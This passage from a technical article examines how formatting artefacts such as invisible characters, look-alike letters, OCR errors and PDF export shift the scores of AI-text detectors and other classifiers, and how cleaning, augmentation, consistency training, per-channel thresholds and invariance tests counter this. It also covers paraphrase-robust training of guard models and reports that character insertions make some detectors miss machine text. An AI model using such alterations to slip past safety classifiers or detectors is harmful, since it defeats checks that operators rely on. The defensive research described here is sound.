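| Mean log-probability | 98% | 100% | 21% | 95% | 14% |
| Log-Rank | 81% | 100% | 23% | 79% | 16% |
| Binoculars | 62% | 31% | 74% | 80% | 62% |
| Lastde | 10% | 68% | 41% | 22% | 37% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 2% | 1% | 69% | 6% | 49% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 0% | 0% | 58% | 3% | 37% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 0% | 0% | 38% | 0% | 9% |
| RADAR | 0% | 2% | 24% | 0% | 13% |
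| HC3 detector | 0% | 0% | 23% | 0% | 0% |

The same characters made some detectors flag nearly every human-written text and others miss nearly every machine-written one. Shill and Nandi found that giving Fast-DetectGPT a larger pair of reference models, based on Falcon-7B, raised its AUC on unaltered RAID texts from 0.828 to 0.854, but also raised the share of altered human texts it flagged from 2% to 99.9%. A comparison on unaltered text alone would therefore have favored the larger models.

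Altering only the machine-written texts hides the problem, because the detector then seems to improve. For the mean log-probability, the AUC was 0.752 when neither group was altered and 0.996 when only the machine texts were. When both groups contained invisible characters, the AUC was 0.576, which is close to chance. Shill and Nandi express the shift in units of the original gap between the average human and machine scores. In their example, human texts moved 2.3 units towards "machine" and machine texts moved 1.4, so a human average of 0 and a machine average of 1 would end at 2.3 and 2.4.

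Shill and Nandi tested 162 combinations of detector and alteration. When they altered only the machine texts, the AUC appeared to rise in 39 combinations, and 31 of these increases were statistically significant. No significant increase remained when they altered the human texts too.

The invisible characters were added much more densely than the few stray ones that copy-pasting leaves. The 98% and 100% therefore show how far scores can move, but can't be used to estimate how often a normal channel would cause false flags. Extra spaces are closer to an everyday artefact. They lowered all nine detectors' detection rates for machine texts, but raised no detector's false-positive rate above about 1%. Added paragraph breaks hardly affected most detectors, but reduced the HC3 detector's rate from 23% to 1%, which agrees with Voznyuk and Grabovoy's finding that this detector treats line breaks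 as a sign of a human writer.

Length also mattered. At its usual threshold, RADAR flagged 61% of human texts that Shill and Nandi had cut to 50 words. An extraction error that loses most of a document could have the same effect, and cleaning cannot restore the missing text.

### The same texts after cleaning

Shill and Nandi then cleaned the altered texts and scored them again with the same thresholds. Their program removed invisible characters, replaced look-alike characters using a table of 47 pairs, and applied NFKC. Of the texts with invisible characters, 97% were restored byte for byte. The other 3% differed only because NFKC had also changed characters that were in the original. The false-positive rate of the mean log-probability fell from 0.985 to 0.010, and every detector returned to its original detection rate.

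The whitespace step is needed for texts with extra spaces. Without it, detection of machine texts recovered to between 0% and 92% of the original rate, depending on the detector. With it, the range was 90% to 100%. Detection of texts with look-alike letters recovered to between 86% and 104%, although the program restored only 31% of these texts exactly, mainly because its table covers the Greek capital that resembles I but not the Cyrillic one. The few foreign letters that remained evidently had little effect on the detectors.

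Shill and Nandi also tried the Unicode Consortium's full list, which has 1,861 look-alikes of ASCII characters.

| | 47-pair table | Full Unicode list |
|---|---|---|
| Altered letters restored, RAID | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Altered letters restored, DetectRL | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Unaltered texts changed, RAID | 2.8% | 15.3% |
| Unaltered texts changed, DetectRL | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Detection after cleaning, relative to unaltered texts, RAID | 86–104% | 80–105% |
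| Detectors that flagged more unaltered human texts, RAID | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The full list restored more letters but also changed many texts that had no errors, partly because it maps look-alikes of the capital I to a lower-case l. Compared with the small table, the full list gave better detection after cleaning for three detectors, worse for four and the same for two, so the main argument against it is the extra false flags.

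Even that comparison isn't entirely fair, because the full-list configuration presumably collapsed whitespace as well. It recovered detection on texts with extra spaces, which a look-alike table can't do. When Shill and Nandi added whitespace collapsing to the small table, one detector, HC3, flagged more unaltered human texts, so whitespace may explain the result for one of the four detectors in the last row. The small table also had an advantage on RAID because it covers the characters RAID's alteration uses. On DetectRL, it restored less than two thirds of the letters. A small table works well for the look-alikes an operator expects, and Shill and Nandi recommend matching the table to them.

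Cleaning also changes some texts that need no repair, which may change their scores. A threshold set on uncleaned text may therefore no longer give the intended false-positive rate after cleaning is added. The study covers only English texts collected in 2024, so it does not show how removing invisible characters affects scores in Persian or Malayalam.

### Restoring text damaged by OCR

Correcting a misread word is riskier than removing a stray space, because a wrong correction can replace a rare word with a common one. Hassan, Wong and Woh (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, built a spelling corrector for biomedical texts that leaves a word alone when the evidence is weak. For a word that isn't in its vocabulary, the program looks for known words that differ by at most two edits, meaning inserted, deleted or replaced characters. It gives each candidate c a score:

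s(c) = frequency of c + fit with the word before + fit with the word after − penalty for each edit

The first three terms are weighted logarithms of probabilities that the program estimates from a collection of biomedical texts. The program replaces the original word t with the best candidate c only if s(c) − s(t) is at least a set margin. As an invented example, suppose the margin is 5, "flrst" scores −20 and "first" scores −9. The difference is 11, so the program makes the correction. If "first" scored −17, the difference would be 3 and the program would keep "flrst".

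Further rules protect words of up to three characters, abbreviations in capitals and identifiers such as "IL-6". The program needs a larger margin to change a word already in the vocabulary, so it would probably not restore the accent in "cafe". It logs the candidates, scores and decision for every word it considers, so an operator can trace each change.

Hassan and colleagues tested the corrector on a classifier that sorts titles and abstracts of COVID-19 papers into prevention, treatment and epidemiology. The classifier uses weighted word counts and logistic regression, and its training texts were clean. The test had 10,000 examples, into which the researchers introduced errors resembling those of OCR. A four-letter word had a 7.5% chance of an error and a nine-letter word a 5% chance. They compared four runs:

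| Run | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Clean text | 0.7732 |
| Damaged text | 0.7654 |
| Damaged text after correction | 0.7717 |
| Clean text passed through the corrector | 0.7721 |

Correction recovered about 80% of the loss, but the loss was only 0.0078 and the gain was 0.0063. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.0001 to 0.0122, which barely excludes zero.

The fourth run checks whether the corrector harms text that needs no correction. It did, by 0.0011, about a sixth of the gain on damaged text. If these differences are treated as averages over documents and a share p of incoming documents is damaged, correcting every document helps only when p × 0.0063 exceeds (1 − p) × 0.0011, or when p is above about 15%. Both differences are too uncertain for this to be more than an illustration, but it supports Hassan and colleagues' advice to switch the corrector on only for sources with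 extraction errors. They also advise keeping the raw text and monitoring how many words the corrector changes per document, since a sudden increase can reveal a faulty parser.

In a separate test on 2,104 selected words, the corrector repaired 94.61% of the errors and made no harmful changes to the correct words. But it must have changed some correct words in whole documents, given the drop on clean text in the fourth run. The main test also favours spelling correction, because a program assigned the three labels by looking for keywords and the classifier counts words. Hassan and colleagues also used BioBERT, an encoder trained on biomedical text, to classify 103 abstracts that a PDF parser had extracted. Correction made no clear difference. They attribute this to the encoder's tolerance of small errors, which is plausible, but 103 abstracts are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

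A language model can correct text without a special vocabulary, but the model's size matters. Bhandari and Harit (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Learning and Retrieval Strategies for Devanagari Post-OCR Correction*, tested eleven models on 10,000 Hindi and 10,000 Marathi sentences. They rendered newspaper sentences as images, degraded them and ran OCR, which got about 36% of the words wrong in Hindi and 35% in Marathi. Prompts could include a few examples of damaged sentences with their corrections. With five examples that contained similar character errors, Gemma-3-27B reduced the word error rate by 55% in Hindi and 33% in Marathi. After correction, roughly one word in six was still wrong in Hindi and nearly one in four in Marathi.

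Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters didn't reliably improve the text, and the smallest, with 3 billion, made more Marathi sentences worse than better. Even models with at least 12 billion parameters improved only 42% to 78% of the Marathi sentences. Bhandari and Harit measured spelling, so the effect on a classifier's score is unknown. Hassan and colleagues point out that rewriting by a language model is often not deterministic. If the model corrects the same scan differently the second time, the classifier receives two different texts, so the cleaning step can cause score drift.

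## Training and calibrating for several channels

Cleaning can't repair some differences between channels, such as the misread letters in the scanned sample sentence. An operator can also train the classifier on text as the channels deliver it, or set separate thresholds for channels whose scores still differ.

### Reformatted copies of both classes

Augmentation means altering training texts at random while keeping their labels. Developers might wrap lines, add Markdown or swap letters that scanning software often confuses. They need to alter texts from every class, or the classifier would learn to use the alteration to predict the class.

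Recall the company whose complaints contained line breaks in 98% of cases and whose praise contained them in 1%. Suppose the training software removes the line breaks from a text that has them with probability 0.75, and adds them to a text that has none with probability 0.25. If a share s of a class had line breaks at first, the new share is

s × (1 − 0.75) + (1 − s) × 0.25 = 0.25

The original share cancels out whenever the two probabilities add up to 1. Here both classes end up at 25%, so the rule "a line break means a complaint" is right for only half of the texts. Stripping the formatting also makes the classes equal, but the model then never trains on wrapped lines, so the operator has to strip every incoming text too.

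Augmentation makes texts from different sources alike only in the features it changes. If the mail program wraps lines at 76 characters and the training software wraps them at 60, line length could still reveal the source.

### A penalty on score differences

Augmentation trains the classifier to give each version the right label, but the versions can still get different scores. A complaint that scores 0.95 when typed and 0.70 when wrapped is correct both times at a threshold of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.8 separates the two versions. Consistency training adds a penalty for such differences to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

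L = L_class + λ × d(s(x), s(x′))

L_class measures the errors on the labels, x and x′ are two versions of one text, d measures how far apart their scores are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A common choice for d is the Huber penalty. In its standard form, with u as the difference between the scores, it is

d = ½u² if |u| ≤ 1, and |u| − ½ otherwise

Logits of 2.4 and 2.0 give a penalty of 0.08, and logits of 5 and 2 give a penalty of 2.5. The penalty grows linearly for large differences, so a few extreme pairs don't dominate the training.

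With several classes, the penalty can compare whole lists of probabilities. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence for this, which is zero when two lists are identical:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / mᵢ), with mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2

The study builds on a method that compares a clean version of a text with an altered one. The study had no clean version, so it averaged the divergence over every pair of formats. This suits an operator with several channels, because none of them has to serve as the standard. Four versions of a text, such as typed, PDF, email and HTML, would give six pairs.

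A classifier that returns 0.5 for every text gets no penalty, so label errors must remain the larger part of the loss. The penalty doesn't always help. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) added one to a classifier of user requests, using copies with swapped, deleted or repeated words. Accuracy went from 91.56% to 90.92% and consistency from 89.4% to 89.0%, both changes within the noise, while training took 3.4 times as long. The paper's explanation is that the classifier's original training already pulled texts of the same class together.

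### MELD, a detector that combines the methods

*MELD* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-text detector that uses augmentation, a consistency penalty and cleaning. The detector is an encoder with about a billion parameters. Its 10.3 million training examples include about 1.25 million scientific passages from before 2021, each paired with a language model's rewrite.

These pairs contained the line-break shortcut again, because the human passages kept the line breaks of their source files. The density of line breaks alone separated human from machine in 93% of the pairs. Li and colleagues removed or added line wraps with probability 0.75 in both classes, which reduced the figure to 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance. They removed Markdown with probability 0.75 and added it with probability 0.25, as in the example above.

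For 15% of the training examples, the software also makes two randomly formatted versions of the text and applies a Huber penalty to the difference between their scores. The full loss is

L = L_fam + 0.15 L_op + 0.15 L_famCE + 0.10 L_null

L_fam measures how well the detector separates human writing from the output of each of seven language model families. L_op trains it to identify the kind of rewriting, L_famCE trains it to identify the model family, and L_null is the consistency penalty.

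Before scoring a text, MELD applies a step that Li and colleagues call format normalisation, which replaces look-alike letters, removes invisible characters and markup, and collapses whitespace. Every reformatting on their list should then produce the same string and so the same score, which is the condition C(f(x)) = C(x) from the previous section. They checked 484,396 combinations of reformattings and found no violation. The guarantee covers only the reformattings on the list, so a misread letter or a missing page can still change the score.

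To measure the penalty's effect, Li and colleagues trained a version without it and switched normalisation off. In its worst format, this version flagged 8.60% of human texts (16 in a test with 186 documents), compared with 1.61% (3 texts) for the full model. With normalisation on, both versions flagged 0.54%, or one text. The penalty therefore helps mainly where normalisation misses something. It did not appear to reduce detection, since the full model detected 98.25% of machine texts at an FPR of 1%, compared with 96.84% for the version without the penalty.

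Another test used 400 pairs of human passages and machine rewrites, each in eight formats, including headings, lists, tables and chat layouts. For each detector, Li and colleagues divided the median score change caused by machine rewriting by the median change caused by reformatting. A ratio below 1 means reformatting changes the score more than machine rewriting does.

| Detector | Rewriting / reformatting ratio | Human texts flagged in the worst format | Same, after normalisation |
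|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 detector | 2.5 | 4.3% | 0.8% |
| GPT-2 detector | 1.8 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| ModernBERT-Detect | 0.9 | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| MELD | 31.7 | 1.8% | 1.0% |

Normalisation brought all four detectors to about the same rate, even though three of them weren't trained for it. For predictable layout changes, an operator can therefore get most of the benefit without training a new model.

MELD ranked first among open-source detectors on the RAID benchmark's public leaderboard when Li and colleagues accessed it on 23 September 2026. Across all settings, including altered texts, it detected 99.24% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 88.23% for ModernBERT-Detect, the next-best open-source entry, and 98.21% for Grammarly's commercial detector. Grammarly had a slightly higher AUC (99.87 against 99.82). MELD was trained partly on RAID texts, so its ranking shows how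 well it handles a familiar kind of text.

Li and colleagues measured the other figures themselves, including a detection rate of 99.7% at an FPR of 1% on a test set they built with texts from four newer chat models. In the main text, they describe five other test collections as excluded from training, but an appendix lists three of them as training sources, perhaps because the team trained on different parts of them. All the tests used English texts.

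### Guard models trained on paraphrases

Consistency training can also target changes in wording. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) give an example of a guard model that scored the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." 0.98 for safety but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." only 0.41. They retrained six open guard models, a small and a large version each of Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma.

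The method needs no human labels. A language model writes several paraphrases of a reply and discards those that change the meaning. The guard model scores the rest, the software picks one target score p̂ for the whole set, and training reduces the average distance from it:

L = (1/n) × (|p₁ − p̂| + … + |pₙ − p̂|)

When Pinneri and Louizos used the mean as the target, the models changed their verdicts less often, but partly because their scores drifted towards "safe", and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell. They prefer a target that depends on which side the outliers are on. As an invented example, suppose five versions of a reply score 0.41, 0.45, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.98 for safety. The two high scores skew the distribution upwards, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.45, rather than the mean, 0.65, and training pulls the high scores down. If a few unusually low scores skew the distribution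 downwards, the target is the 75th percentile, and in a balanced set it is the 40th.

The table shows the average label flip rate and the accuracy on the benchmark before and after training.

| Guard model | Label flips before | Label flips after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 44.53% | 24.66% | 72.49% | 74.54% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 50.91% | 18.18% | 68.72% | 72.03% |
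| Granite Guardian, 8B | 27.87% | 9.14% | 80.77% | 82.89% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 28.36% | 15.21% | 79.94% | 79.81% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.82% | 15.65% | 47.73% | 49.06% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 34.99% | 6.54% | 47.96% | 49.12% |

The reduction is large in every model. Pinneri and Louizos count a reply as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases changes the verdict, so if each of ten paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of changing it, about 40% of replies would count as flipped. The percentages are also averages that give equal weight to replies the model first rated confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe, rather than shares of all replies. For the larger Llama Guard, the rates for these groups were 50.00%, 83.33% and 0.25%, so the overall share would be far below the 44.53% average if most replies were confidently safe.

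The gains carried over only partly to styles that weren't in the training data, such as legal language and pirate talk. The flip rate fell in all six models among replies first rated unsafe, but rose in three among replies first rated confidently safe, for example from 18.90% to 26.85% in the larger Granite Guardian.

The same training could use reformatted copies instead of paraphrases, though Pinneri and Louizos didn't test this. It would avoid a weak point of the method, the check that a paraphrase keeps the meaning, because a wrapped line or a curly apostrophe doesn't need one. On a public set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs the checking model accepted at its basic setting were equivalent according to human ratings. A stricter setting raised this to 92% but accepted only 6.5% of the equivalent pairs.

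### Noise that matches the channel

Altered training copies help more when the alterations resemble those the channel makes. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that models of very different designs lose accuracy at nearly the same rate when words are missing, but at different rates when single characters are wrong. They attribute this difference to the tokeniser. They also found that training on noisy text can build tolerance to errors at a chosen scale, either characters or words. Dropping random words is therefore unlikely to be the best preparation for scans with misread letters.

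Ochilov and colleagues, whose count of wrong-alphabet errors in Uzbek documents appeared earlier, tested how artificial errors in the training data affect a model that corrects OCR errors. They trained the model twice with the same architecture, texts and settings, changing only the artificial errors, and ran both versions on 5,204 lines from real scans.

| Training errors | Character error rate after correction | Change in errors |
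|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.78% | – |
| Random visual errors | 6.19% | 7.1% more |
| Wrong-alphabet letters, as in the real scans | 4.91% | 15.1% fewer |

Training on errors that the real equipment didn't make gave worse results than leaving the text uncorrected. The final system made 36.2% fewer errors, but the improvement can't all be attributed to the noise, because the system also trained on texts closer to the scanned reports and rejected any correction that changed more than three characters. Its error generator also matched the proportions of errors in the test scans, so the result may be somewhat better than it would be on new documents.

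Tests on artificial errors can be misleading. A simple rule-based corrector restored 99.3% of the wrong letters that Ochilov and colleagues had inserted themselves but only 7.2% of those in the real scans. All these figures come from one organisation's documents and concern correction, so the size of the effect on a classifier is unknown. Artificial errors probably make classifier tests misleading too, and an operator can make the errors more realistic by comparing a sample of scanned lines with correct transcriptions and copying the errors that actually occur.

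### Models that read bytes

Another remedy is to avoid subword tokenisers. A byte-level model processes the UTF-8 bytes of a text, and a character-level model processes its code points. For a byte-level model, "first" and "flrst" differ in one byte out of five, whereas their subword tokens may have nothing in common. Altıntaş and colleagues observed that tokenisers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to such errors, but in their comparison the byte-level ByT5 was no more robust on average than most of the others.

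Byte-level models need Unicode normalisation and whitespace rules as much as other models do, because two versions of the same text can still differ in their bytes. The two forms of é, for example, consist of different bytes.

Byte-level models also have to process longer inputs. The typed sample sentence has 37 bytes, several times its number of subword tokens, so newer designs group the bytes into chunks before the main model processes them. Training such a model from scratch takes a lot of computation. In *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026) instead converted existing language models, using about 125 billion bytes of text. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score fell from 56.0 to 51.8 for a Llama model with three billion parameters and from 73.0 to 68.5 for a Qwen model with four billion. These are general language models, and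 a classifier might lose less. But a byte-level model seems worthwhile mainly for channels with many misread letters, since cleaning the text is an easier way to handle stray spaces and quotation marks.

### Thresholds by channel

If scores still differ between channels after cleaning and training, the operator can give each channel its own threshold. The need for this is easy to miss in an overall FPR, which is an average weighted by each channel's share of the harmless texts. Suppose a filter flags 1% of harmless typed texts and 4% of harmless PDF texts, and a tenth of the texts come from PDFs:

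0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.3%

Out of 10,000 harmless texts, the filter flags 90 of the 9,000 typed ones (1%) and 40 of the 1,000 from PDFs (4%). The overall rate of 1.3% is close to a 1% target, but PDF users send a tenth of the texts and receive almost a third of the false flags.

The operator sets each channel's threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of harmless texts from that channel, which gives an FPR of 1%. If PDF export raises every score by 0.02, the PDF threshold moves from, say, 0.90 to 0.92, and both false flags and detections return to their rates for typed text. If the export also changes the texts' ranking by score, a new threshold restores the FPR but lets more harmful texts through.

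Small samples make such thresholds unreliable. With 1,000 harmless texts, the 99th percentile depends on about ten of them, and the true FPR could easily be between roughly 0.4% and 1.6%. With 100 texts, the percentile depends on one or two. A channel with little traffic may have to share a threshold with a similar channel.

Channels often differ in text length as well as formatting. Li and colleagues set MELD's thresholds from 22,190 human texts in nine genres. At a nominal FPR of 1%, MELD flagged 1.6% of human texts in the validation data, but 5.5% of those with at most 192 words. An operator who applied the stored threshold to short chat messages could therefore get more than five times the intended FPR, even on clean text. Li and colleagues advise setting new thresholds from local human text, which requires no machine-written examples.

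MELD's scoring may explain part of this. MELD gives each token a score within a range of 60 and averages the highest quarter to get the document's score. If m of n token scores change, the document's score can change by at most 60 × m / (n/4). Changing one token's score can therefore shift the document's score by up to 0.5 in a text of 480 tokens and up to 6 in a text of 40, so a short text's score depends much more on single words.

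Other studies adjust thresholds by subject or by text. *READER* (2026) tested existing AI-text detectors using the best threshold for each subject area and then the best single threshold, and most were less accurate with the single one. *MoSEs* (2025) estimates a threshold for each text from its features, which could help an operator who doesn't know which channel a text came through.

Rescaling the scores can't replace separate thresholds for each channel. A common method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a positive number T so that the scores better match the actual share of correct answers. Pinneri and Louizos show that this never changes a decision at a threshold of 0.5, because each logit keeps its sign. If one channel's logits are all too high by 0.4, the operator has to subtract 0.4, which is equivalent to raising that channel's threshold.

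### Do separate thresholds treat users unequally?

With thresholds of 0.90 for typed text and 0.92 for PDFs, a typed message with a score of 0.91 gets flagged and a PDF with the same score doesn't. A user could reasonably call this unfair, especially if the words are the same. The objection is more serious if different groups of users tend to use different channels, for instance if older customers send more scans.

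A single threshold already treats users unequally. In the example above, a harmless PDF is four times as likely to be falsely flagged as the typed text, because of characters its author never chose. Separate thresholds use different cut-offs to make the error rates equal, and they depend on how a text arrived rather than on who wrote it. Jang, Shi and Wang go further in *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification*, setting thresholds for demographic groups to meet fairness requirements. That raises harder legal and ethical questions than a threshold for PDF files.

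The loss of accuracy can be small. *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization* (2025) set thresholds by attributes such as text length and writing style for nine AI-text detectors. Accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. The differences between groups shrank by 27.4%, averaged over five measures of fairness, so most of the difference remained.

Equal false-positive rates also don't guarantee equal detection. If scanning makes harmful and harmless texts harder to tell apart, a threshold that keeps the false-positive rate equal for scans will miss more harmful ones. The reply is therefore strongest for differences that cleaning can't remove, such as scanning errors and text length. When two versions differ only in line breaks or apostrophes, cleaning is fairer because both versions then get the same score and need only one threshold.

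## Testing before deployment and tracing discrepancies afterwards

Cleaning, retraining and separate thresholds reduce the differences between channels. To find out how much difference remains, an operator has to send the same documents through the real channels and compare the decisions. If a user later complains that one text got two scores, the operator can find the cause by making a similar comparison one processing stage at a time.

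### Invariance tests

The idea for such a test comes from software engineering. A tester without a list of correct answers can still check whether two outputs are related as they should be. For example, a sorting program should return the same result if the tester shuffles the list first. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) applied this idea to language models in CheckList, a method for testing specific abilities that overall accuracy doesn't reveal. In a CheckList invariance test, the tester changes a text in a way that shouldn't affect the label, such as adding a typo or replacing one place name with another, and checks that the prediction stays the same. These tests don't require correct labels, so an operator can run them on ordinary incoming texts.

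A classifier that gives every text the same score passes any invariance test. CheckList's other two types of test guard against this. A minimum functionality test is a small set of simple labelled examples, such as ten obvious complaints and ten obvious messages of praise. A directional expectation test changes a text so that the prediction should move in a known direction. For instance, adding "I want my money back" shouldn't lower a complaint score.

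Later work extends the method in several ways:

- *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's alterations to large language models, which operators can also use as classifiers.
- *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* adds an automatic check that the words are unchanged, and a placebo alteration for comparison.
- Kasa and colleagues keep the text fixed and change one running condition at a time, such as the padding or the batch size, to measure how far the prediction moves without any change to the text.

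### A test in seven steps

1. **List the real channels.** One upload page can contain several. A PDF exported from a word processor and a scanned PDF need separate entries if different programs extract their text. The list should record the version of each program.
2. **Collect distinct source documents.** The set needs both harmless and harmful texts, because an artefact can move the two groups differently. Most texts score far from the threshold, so it also helps to add a group of borderline texts and report it separately.
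3. **Send every document through every channel.** Someone pastes the text from a word processor, exports it to PDF and uploads it, forwards it by email, or prints and scans it. The operator saves the string that reaches the classifier.
4. **Add simulated changes.** A program can wrap the lines of thousands of texts, but printing and scanning them is slow. Simulation also shows the effect of one artefact at a time. It comes second because a tester can simulate only the artefacts they know about, and at realistic rates only after measuring them in the real round trips.
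5. **Check that the words are unchanged.** Both versions should pass the comparison of letters and digits used for the format counterfactuals. A ligature counts as a letter, so "ﬁrst" and "first" would fail the check. Applying NFKC to both copies beforehand prevents this, and the copies sent to the classifier stay as they were.
6. **Score all versions on the production system**, with its threshold, number format, batching and padding. The operator should also send the typed version a second time as a control, because serving conditions alone can change some decisions.
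7. **Report the results for each channel**, and name the worst one, which an average could hide.

Real round trips sometimes fail the check in step 5, for instance when a scan contains misread letters. Those texts should stay in the results as a separate group. Users will send damaged scans too, and removing these texts would make scanning look as harmless as retyping.

Step 6 matters because the system tested can differ from the system in use. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a project to classify patients' messages by urgency. It reports two gaps between the decision rule the developer tuned, the one the release check scored and the one the service applied. The service now reads the text length, score calibration and thresholds from the model's own files, and does not start if the settings conflict.

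### Reading the results

The table shows an invented report for a filter with a threshold of 0.90. The operator sent 2,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful texts through each channel. In typed form, the filter flagged 20 of the harmless texts and 900 of the harmful ones. Each pair of numbers shows how many texts the filter newly flagged and how many it stopped flagging.

| Channel | Harmless texts: newly / no longer flagged | Harmful texts: newly / no longer flagged | Flip rate | FPR | Harmful texts detected | Median score drift |
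|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, sent again | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0.03% | 1.0% | 89.9% | 0.000 |
| Word processor | 2 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 0.2% | 1.05% | 89.9% | 0.002 |
| PDF export | 11 / 1 | 9 / 1 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 90.8% | 0.014 |
| Quoted email | 1 / 9 | 2 / 36 | 1.6% | 0.6% | 86.6% | 0.021 |
| Scan | 15 / 9 | 20 / 64 | 3.6% | 1.3% | 85.6% | 0.035 |

The PDF channel would pass a 1% limit on the flip rate, but its FPR is 50% higher than for typed text. This is probably not chance, because 11 of the 12 harmless texts whose label flipped became flagged. If PDF export were equally likely to flip a text either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time.

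The quoted emails have the lowest FPR in the table, but the filter also detects fewer harmful texts among them. Scores have dropped for both harmful and harmless emails, so a lower threshold for email may restore both rates. Among the scans, many texts changed in each direction. A new threshold can't undo that, so the operator would have to improve the OCR or send borderline scans to a person.

The overall flip rate also depends on the mix of harmless and harmful texts, so the two groups need separate figures. Scanning changed 1.2% of the decisions on harmless texts and 8.4% of those on harmful ones. If only 1% of live texts are harmful, the expected flip rate is 0.99 × 1.2% + 0.01 × 8.4%, or about 1.3%, not 3.6%.

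### How many texts to test

Suppose that a channel changes no decisions in a test. Its true flip rate could still be above zero, because the test may have missed the sensitive texts. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent texts show no flip is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For the test to support a flip rate below 1% at 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when p is 1%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

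The operator therefore needs 299 texts. Bayizere gets 368 for the same limit because he uses a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% error on this side.

Testing several channels increases the chance that at least one passes by luck. Suppose that twelve channels each have a true flip rate of exactly 1%, and the operator opens every channel that shows no flips in 299 texts. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one channel passes is about 46%. Dividing the permitted 5% error by twelve corrects for this and raises the requirement to 546 texts per channel. The same 546 texts can be used for all twelve channels.

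| Flips found in a channel | Texts needed, one channel | Texts needed, each of twelve channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 546 |
| 1 | 473 | 761 |
| 2 | 628 | 947 |

The operator needs the larger numbers if it opens channels one by one or wants to state a limit for each. If the system goes live only when all twelve channels pass, 299 texts per channel are enough, because one channel with a flip rate of 1% would block the release at least 95% of the time, even if all the others passed.

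These are minimum numbers, and a good classifier can fail such a small test. With a true flip rate of 0.2%, well within the limit, the chance of no flips is 55% in 299 texts and 34% in 546. A larger sample with a few permitted flips is fairer. Bayizere calculated, again with a two-sided interval, that a model has at least an 80% chance of passing a 1% limit with 720 cases if its true rate is 0.2%, and with 2,470 if it is 0.5%. His calculation was for the share of critical messages that a model calls routine, but the arithmetic is the same for flips.

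Measuring a false-positive rate takes more texts than ruling out a high flip rate. At an FPR of 1%, 300 harmless texts produce about three flags, which is too few to detect a rise to 1.5%. The invented test above used 2,000 texts for this reason.

### Seventeen thousand rows from nine sentences

The formulas assume that the texts are independent, and KinyaMed shows how badly this assumption can fail. Bayizere was building a classifier that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda into critical, urgent and routine. A program generated the test data by surrounding fixed sentences with different greetings, time expressions and closing lines, so one sentence about a fever and a rash became 446 rows, all with the same label.

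The test set had 17,942 rows but came from nine sentences, one of which supplied half of them. A confidence interval calculated from the rows would describe how the result varies with the greeting, but an operator wants to know how it would vary with new messages. Bayizere's release check therefore counts distinct sentences, and it withheld all results for this set.

An operator can make the same mistake with templates. Suppose someone sends nine complaints through a PDF export, each with 40 different greetings, and finds no flips. If the greeting makes no difference, the 360 files contain only nine independent texts, far short of the required 299. Finding no flips in nine texts supports only a flip rate below 28%. Copies of one text that arrived through twelve channels also count as one text.

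Bayizere also measured how the trained model reacted to small changes, using 200 inputs drawn from the same nine sentences:

| Change | Predicted urgency changed |
|---|---|
| Capital letters | 31.5% |
| One typing error | 21.0% |
| Punctuation removed | 5.0% |
| Extra whitespace | 0% |

He gives no intervals because nine sentences are too few, and he doesn't claim to know the cause. The training texts contained no capitalised rows, stray spaces or typing errors, which may explain part of the result. The tokeniser also distinguishes capital letters, so a capitalised message is a different input to the model. The model's confidence in the critical class never exceeded 0.55, so even a small drift could change the answer. The zero for whitespace probably reflects the tokeniser, which seems to merge spaces before the model receives them.

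The figures show that this model was unstable, but the nine sentences can't show how unstable it would be on other messages. Bayizere argues against normalising the input before scoring, because that would hide the weakness and discard capital letters that the tokeniser can use. This is a reasonable argument for keeping capital letters, but a weaker one for keeping an invisible character that the patient didn't type.

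Another failure in the project would have passed every invariance test. The model's folder was missing its tokeniser files, but the software loaded the model without an error. The replacement tokeniser had a vocabulary of five tokens and turned every word into the unknown token. The model then gave the same answer to every message, based on how common each class was. Its probabilities looked normal, its answers were repeatable and its labels were in the right order. Bayizere noticed only because the results contradicted an earlier record. His test program now checks the vocabulary size and the share of unknown tokens before it scores anything. Both checks take little compute, and an operator can run them every time the service starts.

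### Release criteria

An operator should write down the limits before running the test, since it is tempting to adjust them to a result. Suitable criteria for the invented filter might be:

- **Identical strings after cleaning** for every reformatting that the pipeline is supposed to remove. This is a property of the program, so a single mismatch is a bug and needs no statistics.
- **A flip rate below 1%** in every channel that leaves the words unchanged, at 95% confidence.
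- **An FPR of at most 1.25%** in each channel, where the target is 1%.
- **A fall of at most two percentage points** in the share of harmful texts detected.
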